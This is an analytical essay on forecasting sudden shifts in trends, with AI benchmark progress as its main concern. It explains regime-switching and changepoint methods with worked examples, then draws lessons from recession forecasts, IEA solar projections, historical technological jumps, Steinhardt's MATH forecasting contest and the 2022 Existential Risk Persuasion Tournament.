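Unlike a trend line with a break, a regime-switching model includes transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one regime to another. An analyst can repair a failed model by giving it a new average from some date on, but this treats the change as something anyone could have predicted with certainty. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, argues that some imperfectly predictable force must have produced the change, so a complete model needs a probability for it. He adds that it is usually prudent to allow for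 a change back.

For an AI forecaster, let the states be slow and fast progress. Let *u* be the chance per period of switching from slow to fast, *v* the chance of switching from fast to slow, and *P* the current probability of the fast state. Before the next observation arrives, the probability of the fast state is

*Q* = (1 − *v*)*P* + *u*(1 − *P*).

When the observation arrives, the forecaster works out the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more probable that observation is in the fast state than in the slow one. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

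new *P* = *LQ* / (*LQ* + 1 − *Q*).

Statisticians call this repeated procedure a *filter*. The forecast for each period is the average of the two states' forecasts, weighted by *Q* and 1 − *Q*.

### Three good half-years

In this invented example, an index gains an average of 3 points per half-year in the slow regime and 7 in the fast one. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points in both regimes. The next three gains are 7, 6 and 8. For now, the regime cannot switch during these three half-years, so *u* and *v* are zero.

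For a gain of *y*, the likelihood ratio is

*L* = exp{[(*y* − 3)² − (*y* − 7)²] / (2 × 3²)} = exp[4(*y* − 5) / 9].

A gain of 5 is halfway between the two averages and gives a ratio of 1, so it favours neither regime. The gains of 7, 6 and 8 give ratios of 2.43, 1.56 and 3.79, which multiply to 14.4. A forecaster who starts with a 5% probability of the fast regime has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%. A forecaster who starts at 1% reaches only 13% with the same evidence.

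In a slow regime, the total over three half-years would reach 21 points only about 1% of the time. That result would probably be significant in a break test, but the forecaster who began at 5% still considers the slow regime slightly more likely. The two results are compatible because the test doesn't account for how rare regime changes are.

The next table shows how the choice of prior affects the forecaster's errors. Its last two columns give the chance that the forecaster thinks the fast regime is more likely than not after any three half-years, first if the pace is fast and then if it is still slow.

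| Prior on the fast regime | Probability after gains of 7, 6 and 8 | Forecast for the next gain | Chance of favouring "fast" if the pace is fast | Chance of favouring "fast" if the pace is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 6.1 | 71% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 43% | 4.7 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 13% | 3.5 | 20% | 0.1% |

The prior determines how long a forecaster takes to recognise the fast regime. Each half-year in which the gain matches the fast regime's average multiplies the odds of that regime by 2.43. Someone who starts at 5% needs four such half-years before the fast regime becomes the more likely one, someone at 1% needs six, and someone at 0.1% needs eight, or four years. A forecaster who starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. But a forecaster who starts at 20% wrongly favours the fast regime about five times as often as one who starts at 5%.

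If the 43% probability is right, the weighted forecast of 4.7 has an expected squared error of 12.9, compared with 15.9 for continuing to forecast 3 and 18.1 for moving all the way to 7. The weighted forecast has the lowest expected error of the three even though neither regime averages 4.7.

For questions about a threshold, the forecaster should estimate the probability of crossing it in each regime, then weight those probabilities by how likely each regime is. Consider whether the index will gain at least 25 points over the next two years. If the regime stays the same, the chance is 69% in the fast regime and 1.5% in the slow one, for a weighted chance of 31%. Someone who takes the average forecast of 18.9 points and adds only the ordinary noise gets about half that, 15%, because this method leaves out the uncertainty about which regime is in force.

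### Letting the regime switch

Now suppose the forecaster is sure that progress was slow before the first of these half-years, but thinks there is a 5% chance of speeding up in any half-year and a 10% chance of slowing down again. The fast regime then lasts five years on average. The filter gives these results:

| Half-year | Probability of fast before the gain | Forecast | Actual gain | Probability of fast after the gain |
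|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.2 | 7 | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 3.6 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 | 23% | 3.9 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | | |

The final probability is 53%, compared with 43% when the regime could not switch. The difference arises because the pace may not have switched until the second or third half-year, and those two possibilities together account for 22 of the 53 percentage points. If the chance of speeding up is 1% each half-year, the filter reaches only 17%.

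The later gains also change the estimates for earlier periods. After the first half-year, the forecaster gave an 11% chance that the pace was already fast. Given all three gains, the probability that it was fast in that half-year rises to 32%. Economists call this revised figure a *smoothed* estimate, and such revisions are one reason breaks look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time.

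For forecasts several years ahead, the chance of slowing down matters as much as the evidence for a speed-up. With these transition probabilities, the index spends a third of its time in the fast regime over the long run, so its average gain is 4.3 points. The forecast for a half-year five years away is 4.5 points, close to that average despite the three strong gains. If the fast regime is permanent, *v* is zero and the forecast rises towards 7. A forecaster who has never seen a fast period end has little evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

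### Where the probabilities come from

With a long series, the analyst can estimate the averages, the noise and the transition probabilities together by choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Hamilton warns that data often contain few transitions, so most applications keep the transition probabilities constant and allow only two or three regimes. The analyst can't use the usual likelihood-ratio test to decide between one regime and two, because with only one regime the transition probabilities have no true values to estimate.

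Switching models have been hard to estimate even for US output, which has decades of quarterly figures. In *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, Boldin applied Hamilton's exact 1989 specification to revised data. He got estimates similar to Hamilton's only for the same years, 1952 to 1984, and only when the computer's search began from particular values. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and neither divided the period into ordinary recessions and expansions. When he added more years, Hamilton's solution disappeared. These results weaken the case for the original equations more than the case for two regimes. Hamilton later used a simpler model and found that estimates from output data alone were close to those implied by the official dates of recessions.

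AI forecasters have much less to work with. Suppose a forecaster has ten half-years of data, in which the pace switched once. The best estimate of the chance of a switch is 10% per half-year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25% to 45%. If the forecaster uses those two limits as priors in the calculation without switching, gains of 7, 6 and 8 give a probability of about 3% or about 92%. The forecaster's judgment about how often the pace switches therefore affects the answer more than the three half-years of data do. It is better to state that judgment and show the forecast for several switch rates.

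### How much old data to keep

A forecaster who is convinced that the pace has changed still has to estimate the new pace. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding all data from before the break can make forecasts worse. Older data bias the estimate towards the old pace, but they also average out noise, and this benefit can outweigh the bias.

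Take *n* half-years since the break and add the last *m* from before it. If the pace changed by *d* and the noise has variance *σ*², the average of all these gains estimates the new pace with a mean squared error of

[*md* / (*m* + *n*)]² + *σ*² / (*m* + *n*).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the effect of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the pace changed by 4 points, and there are three new half-years, the error is 3.0 using only the new data. Adding one old half-year raises it to 3.25, so the forecaster does better without the old data. If the pace changed by only 2 points, adding two old half-years lowers the error from 3.0 to 2.4. Just after a break, when there is only one new half-year, adding one old half-year helps even if the change is 4 points. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are worth keeping when the break is small or recent, or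 when the data have become noisier since.

The formula requires the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of choosing the window, using 5,000 simulated series for each setting, and found that no method was best in every setting. Calculating the best trade-off generally worked slightly worse than discarding the data from before the estimated break, because of errors in the estimated date and size. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 62. For one kind of small break, averaging the forecasts from many windows of different lengths worked better than estimating a date.

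### A pace with no precedent

In the worked example, the forecaster knew that fast progress meant 7 points per half-year. Before the first fast period, nobody has the data to estimate that figure. The main limit of regime-switching models is that they can recognise only regimes that have occurred before, because a new regime has no estimated parameters.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that works even if regimes never recur. It assigns a probability to every possible *run length*, the time since the last change. With each new observation, a run either continues or ends, and the method gives more weight to the run lengths whose data best predicted that observation. The forecast is the weighted average of the predictions from all run lengths. The *hazard rate*, the chance that a run ends in any period, is the prior probability of a switch.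 Adams and MacKay set it at 1 in 250 per day for stock returns and 1 in 1,000 per week for deadly explosions in coal mines.

After a change, the method draws the new average from a prior distribution that the forecaster has to supply. Suppose the hazard is 5% per half-year, the old pace is known to be 3, and any new pace comes from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 4. After gains of 7, 6 and 8, the probability that the pace has changed is 28%, and the forecast for the next gain is 3.9. The two-regime filter gave 53% and 5.0 with the same gains and the same 5% chance of a switch. The evidence for a change is weaker here because the new pace could fall anywhere in a wide range, including below the old pace, which makes gains of around 7 less likely after a change than they were in the two-regime filter.

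Forecasters can base the prior for the new pace on earlier breaks, if there are any. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) estimates how large past breaks were and how long each regime lasted, and uses these estimates to allow for new breaks during the forecast period. For interest rates on US Treasury bills, its forecasts beat methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. With only one or two past breaks, however, the forecaster's assumptions would largely determine how big a jump the method allows for.

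## Recessions, solar power and sudden advances in other technologies

Other fields have longer records of breaks in trend than AI does. Forecasters in those fields failed for different reasons, and fixing one kind of failure can make another worse.

### Recessions

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. They used predictions that the firm Consensus Economics regularly collects from private forecasters, and counted how often the average growth prediction was below zero.

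| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 points |

Between April and October of the year before a recession, forecasters cut their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by too little. The average forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3% in January 2008 and took most of the next two years to fall to −3%, roughly the actual figure.

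Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, so the cases are far from independent. But forecasters had predicted none of the 70 recessions before the global financial crisis by the previous April, so the result doesn't depend on that year. A second source would hardly have helped. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had predicted six of the 153 by the same point, and its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private forecasters. Ahir and Loungani, in a column on VoxEU, found that forecasts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were also very close to the private average.

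Forecasters miss recessions partly because output seldom falls. Suppose next year's growth is normally distributed around 3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The chance of a recession is then 11.5%, close to the rate in the data. A forecaster who knows this distribution exactly will still forecast 3% and miss every recession. In recession years that forecast will be 4.2 points too high on average, because looking only at recessions selects the years with the worst growth. The central forecast falls below zero only when the chance of a recession passes 50%.

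A long list of missed recessions is therefore weak evidence that economists forecast badly. An and colleagues found better evidence in how forecasts were revised across all 1,306 cases. When forecasters cut a forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. If they had taken in all the news at once, the first revision would not have predicted the second. The economist William Nordhaus had described this slow adjustment in 1987, writing that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". In recession years, the link between successive revisions was too weak to distinguish from zero, so forecasters seem to react faster once a downturn is under way.

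An and colleagues suggest that reputation may also matter, since a forecaster could lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than by missing a real one, which most others will have missed too. To see whether forecasters lacked information, they looked at 175 booms, years in which growth was unusually high for the country. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. They take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information, since economic models rarely produce large swings in either direction. But a forecaster who is afraid to differ from the others would also avoid predicting an extraordinary boom, so the result doesn't rule out reputation as a cause.

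Forecasters miss turning points of this kind partly because of how they report their views. "Growth of 3%, with a 12% chance of a recession" would have been a good forecast in most years, and users could have watched for a rise in the probability. The rare warnings were also informative. When the average forecast fell below zero in April of the year before, a recession followed in 5 of 13 cases, about three times the base rate.

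### Solar power

Economists overestimated growth in recessions and underestimated it in booms, so no fixed adjustment would have corrected both errors. Solar forecasts, by contrast, were nearly always too low. The annual *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projects how much solar capacity the world will add. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the projections in 13 editions with what happened. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy’s rapid growth* (2017) quotes his conclusion that every outlook since 2002 had assumed the solar industry would hardly grow or would even contract.

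If each projection had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of thirteen misses in a row on the same side would have been 1 in 8,192. After five editions, it would already have been 1 in 32. Anyone who recorded whether each projection was too high or too low could have spotted the fault within a few years.

In early 2016, the IEA expected the world to add about 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling off from 2017 (Business Insider, *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*, 2024). The main scenario in its 2018 outlook had annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The IEA later estimated that the world added almost 135 GW in 2020, 23% more than the year before (PV Tech, *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*).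 In 2025 the world added 605 GW, more than six times what the 2018 scenario projected for 2035 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026).

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA kept repeating the same error. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest data but hardly changed the flat projection that followed, which corrected the level but not the slope. A no-change forecast soon recovers from a single shift in the average, but solar additions kept growing by larger amounts, so the errors grew too.

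The agency replies that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and show where stated policies would lead if governments went no further. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes the two versions now in use. The stated-policies scenario includes firmly developed plans even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their pledges. The current-policies scenario counts only measures already in law or in force. Under rules like these, a subsidy ends on schedule in the scenario, even if governments have renewed similar subsidies many times.

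That is a fair description of a scenario, but governments kept adding support for solar power, and a forecaster could have treated that as a trend too. The reply also doesn't cover the IEA's separate renewables reports, which do contain forecasts. In 2021 the agency expected annual solar additions to pass 160 GW by 2022. Growth figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe imply that the world added about 240 GW in 2022, though its measure ran about 10% higher than the IEA's in 2025. In December 2022 the IEA made what it called its "largest ever upward revision" to its renewables forecast. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that the agency was now forecasting 76% more growth than two years earlier. The agency attributed the change to a wave of new policies, so policy does explain some of the earlier shortfall.

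Private analysts, who were free to guess what governments would do, made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual additions to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, a level they passed in 2020. The research firm BloombergNEF admitted that its forecasts had almost always been either close or much too low. These analysts probably underestimated how far costs would fall. pv magazine (2022) reports that panel prices fell by 80% in a decade as manufacturers grew and improved their methods. Lower prices led to more installations, which allowed manufacturers to cut prices again.

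Extending the trend would have been better than a flat line, but it was not reliable either. The table applies three simple rules to the additions in 2020 and 2023. The first column uses the IEA's count and the second uses SolarPower Europe's, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

| Rule | Forecast for 2025, made from 2020 data | Forecast for 2025, made from 2023 data |
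|---|---|---|
| No change | 135 GW | 452 GW |
| Repeat the latest yearly gain | 260 GW | 870 GW |
| Repeat the latest percentage growth | 380 GW | 1,550 GW |
| Actual additions | 605 GW | 664 GW |

Forecasts made from 2020 were too low under all three rules, and the no-change forecast was the worst. But growth was 85% in 2023, and a forecaster who expected two more such years would have predicted more than twice the actual figure. The no-change forecast from 2023 was too low by about the same amount. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also expected too much progress from climate technology.

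Later outlooks were less flat. The 2020 edition changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that this significantly raised the projections. The 2022 edition projected that annual additions would rise from 150 GW in 2021 to 650 GW in 2030, or about 18% a year. They actually grew 42% a year up to 2025, nearly reaching the 2030 figure five years early.

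The projections have since flattened again. The 2025 outlook's two scenarios average 540 and 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports a forecast of 3,600 GW over the six years from 2026, or 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 level.

A flat forecast may be right this time. SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in more than two decades, mainly because of a 24% drop in China (pv Europe, *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*). China installed 79% less solar in April 2026 than in April 2025 (Patel, 2026, *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*). Someone who doubled the IEA's projections because of its record of underestimates would have badly overestimated additions in 2026.

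### How common are sudden jumps?

The IEA's past errors contained a warning about its slope. Before a sudden jump, by contrast, a trend-continuation forecast may have been accurate for decades, so a forecaster has to look at how often jumps have happened in other technologies. Researchers at the group AI Impacts tried to count them in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they updated until 2020. They measured each advance in years of earlier progress:

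jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ previous gain per year) − years elapsed.

If a series had been gaining 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the researchers counted a jump of 95 years. For series that grew exponentially, they compared the gain with the past growth rate instead.

They examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the ratings of chess programs, and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to a century or more. Many jumps occurred in short or noisy series, where points far from the trend are expected, so a researcher judged which ones clearly departed from an established trend. That left 14 jumps of at least a century, which came from ten events and occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

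*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes sudden jumps in explosive power and in the speed of transatlantic messages. Over about a thousand years, explosives had doubled in power twice, from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added eleven doublings at once. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. For short messages, that was a jump of 2,085 years. However, the cable failed after about a month, and a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

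As the telegraph shows, the size of a jump depends on what one measures. The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Famous inventions often left no jump in the measures that people cared about. For example, US deaths from syphilis fell after penicillin arrived, but they were already falling quickly. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made image recognition far more accurate, was only a few years ahead of its trend. The AlexNet result is weak evidence, though, because that trend covered just two earlier years.

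How early an advance seems also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in warship size. Grace notes that warship sizes fitted an accelerating, hyperbolic curve better, and on that curve the ship was 11 to 13 years early.

For a forecaster who wants a base rate, the biggest problem is how the trends were chosen. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty for examples and searching online for graphs with abrupt changes. They then favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. They call the sample heavily skewed towards large jumps, and treat the 32% of trends with a clear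 jump of a century or more as an upper bound at best. They also studied some trends for only part of their history, which biases the figure somewhat the other way. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately lists "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the technologies, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

The 32% also covers long histories, so it is not the chance of a jump next year. On average, each trend had about one clear jump of a century or more per thousand years. At that rate, a forecaster who follows twenty unrelated measures for a decade has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. The true chance is lower if the selected trends were unusually prone to jumps. However, jumps may be more common in narrow features of AI systems than in their overall usefulness.

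Some jumps might have been predictable. The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, cut the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. A missile that coasts that far without power has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace argues that someone who watched rocket speeds could have foreseen a large jump once rockets had the range. Earlier records alone would not have revealed this, because ships and aircraft had set all of them.

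A jump can also start a faster trend. In 1987 physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend, and progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The pace changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It also gives the share of speed-ups that came with jumps, while a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the share of jumps that led to speed-ups. That share is lower, because six of the 20 trends with jumps had no jump that coincided with a change of pace. Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, or a structure taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand.

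## The MATH contest and the 2022 tournament

The histories of ships and explosives give a rough idea of how often technologies jump, but nobody recorded beforehand how likely people thought those jumps were. In 2021 and 2022, two groups of forecasters did record probabilities for future AI results, and many of those results are now known.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. His research group had built one of them, MATH. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, describes it as 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Models have to produce their own answers to MATH problems, whereas MMLU, the second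 benchmark, consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested whether models could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

MATH looked very hard. The best model solved 6.9% of the problems, and the benchmark's creators found that accuracy rose only slowly as models grew. They concluded that if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms, not just larger models. Clark called the benchmark "unbeatable" in a headline.

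Steinhardt recruited 60 to 70 forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 over the four years, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for every score. The table compares their central forecasts with the results after the first year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by 30 June 2022 |
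|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, in the far upper tail of their forecasts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

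They had nevertheless expected fast progress. Their central forecasts for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These forecasts implied that the ratio of right to wrong answers would roughly double each year, from 0.07 in 2021 to 1.08 in 2025. The actual ratio was 1.01 in June 2022, so nearly four years of expected progress came in less than one. Steinhardt had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high.

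### How Minerva raised the score

Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, writes that it raised the best score from 7% to 50%. Google's researchers trained a large language model further on scientific papers and other technical writing. Steinhardt puts the mathematical material at about 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering. The researchers also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. This helps a lot when a model often reaches the right answer and its wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The MATH scores available to forecasters in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, older OpenAI models tested without step-by-step reasoning or majority voting.

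Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and a no-change forecast would have been more accurate than the forecast of 12.7%. The forecasters were unlucky with the date, but their 2021 forecast for June 2023 was also much too low. They predicted 21%, and the best score was 69.6%.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's website limited how wide some distributions could be. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Their software had no such limit, yet 50.3%, the score reached in 2022, was around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really had been surprising, and that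 the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts from researchers to confirm this, only his own earlier remarks and some conversations.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes how he and his students asked why Minerva had done well, what errors it still made and how much more technical text existed to train on. The MATH result of 69.6% was below his median, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result of 86.4% was above it, at the 66th. *The AI Risk Spectrum* nevertheless presents both forecasts as further underestimates. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he forgot that larger models would also be trained on more data.

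Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. He ranked his own forecasts level with Metaculus's and put Hypermind last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this ranking as a guide to which kinds of forecaster to trust on AI, but the ranking is a weak guide because, as Steinhardt warned, it covers only two benchmarks.

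Models have since come close to a perfect score on MATH. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, while the contest's forecasters had predicted 52% for a date six months later. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, already close to the 90% that Steinhardt used as a rough figure for human experts. Researchers have moved on to harder tests, and Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September 2026 AI had reached 94% on one of them, FrontierMath.

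### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), began just as Minerva appeared and ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were domain experts and *superforecasters*, people who had ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 169 participants and 172 questions, on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and converge (Alexander, *The Extinction Tournament*, 2023), but the groups did not converge.

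By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of questions about long passages), and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for high-school students). The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes, along with the resulting log scores. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' log score | Experts' log score |
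|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.69 on each question, so both groups did worse than a coin toss on all four.

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems under the same rules as human contestants. It worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, which includes the company's announcement, estimates that top contestants need about 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem and about one minute for one from MATH. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal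 standard*, notes that a Google model solved the same five problems and also scored 35 out of 42 points.

By then a gold medal was no longer a remote possibility. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet won gold but that the baseline was already high, thanks to systems such as Google's AlphaProof. The forecasters had made their predictions three years earlier, when other people were also too pessimistic. After Minerva came out, the forecast date on a Metaculus question about an Olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, which was still about four years too late.

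On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scored 1.32 worse than the experts' 8.6%, using the natural-log score. If no AI had won gold, it would have scored only 0.07 better. The superforecasters would need about twenty similar questions on which nothing happened to make up for this one. A 2.3% forecast is better than an 8.6% forecast only if such events happen less than about 5% of the time.

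### Why the same people did well overall

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend.

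People who expected too little change in AI lost to an algorithm that forecast none. The algorithm had no better information about AI, and after Minerva it would have forecast that the MATH record would stay at 50.3%. It did well on average because many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and participants lost accuracy on these by expecting too much change.

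In an invented example, 34 of 38 questions turn out as the status quo implies and four end in a jump. A cautious forecaster who gives the status quo 95% on every question gets a total log score of 13.7, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives each jump a 25% chance, but also expects changes elsewhere and gives the status quo only 80% on the other 34 questions. This forecaster scores 13.1, only slightly better, because the losses on those 34 questions offset most of the gains on the jumps. A forecaster who gave the jumps 25% and the status quo 95% on everything else would score 7.3.

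The experts in the tournament resembled the second forecaster. They were further off than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected more technological change of every kind, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

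The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

### Why the AI forecasts were too low

Some superforecasters probably knew too little about AI. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's result. Steinhardt attributes this low estimate to their failure to foresee Minerva, which came out close to that stage's deadline. The experts avoided this mistake, though they may have already seen Minerva's result.

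By the final stage in October, everyone had had time to learn of it. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate future progress. Yet the experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of only about 25%. In 2021, Steinhardt, whose group had built MATH, had himself expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters did. Lack of knowledge can therefore explain much of the gap between superforecasters and experts, but not why both groups' forecasts were too low. On the wider disagreement, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

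A better explanation for the 2021 contest is that forecasters had poor data on the trend. They had only a few MATH scores, all from models that did not reason step by step, and these scores did not show what a new method could do. A commenter on Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the missing last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The item in which Clark presented MATH as the exception also listed four more benchmarks that new models quickly made obsolete.

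LAMBADA is an easy example to pick in hindsight, and scores on altered images rose more slowly than the contest's forecasters expected. Still, a forecaster who had collected first-year gains on many benchmarks would probably have assigned more than a negligible chance to a score above 50% on MATH.

Poor data are less of an excuse for the forecasts made after Minerva. Suppose a forecaster had treated Minerva's result as a one-time jump and then assumed the same pace as the contest's forecasters, with the ratio of right to wrong answers doubling every year. That forecaster would have predicted a MATH score of 80% by mid-2024 and 85% by the end of the year. The tournament's AI experts gave a median forecast of 80% for 2024, so they may have reasoned in roughly this way. The score actually rose to 94.8%, which means the ratio doubled about 1.7 times a year. The experts had accounted for the jump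 but expected too little progress after it.

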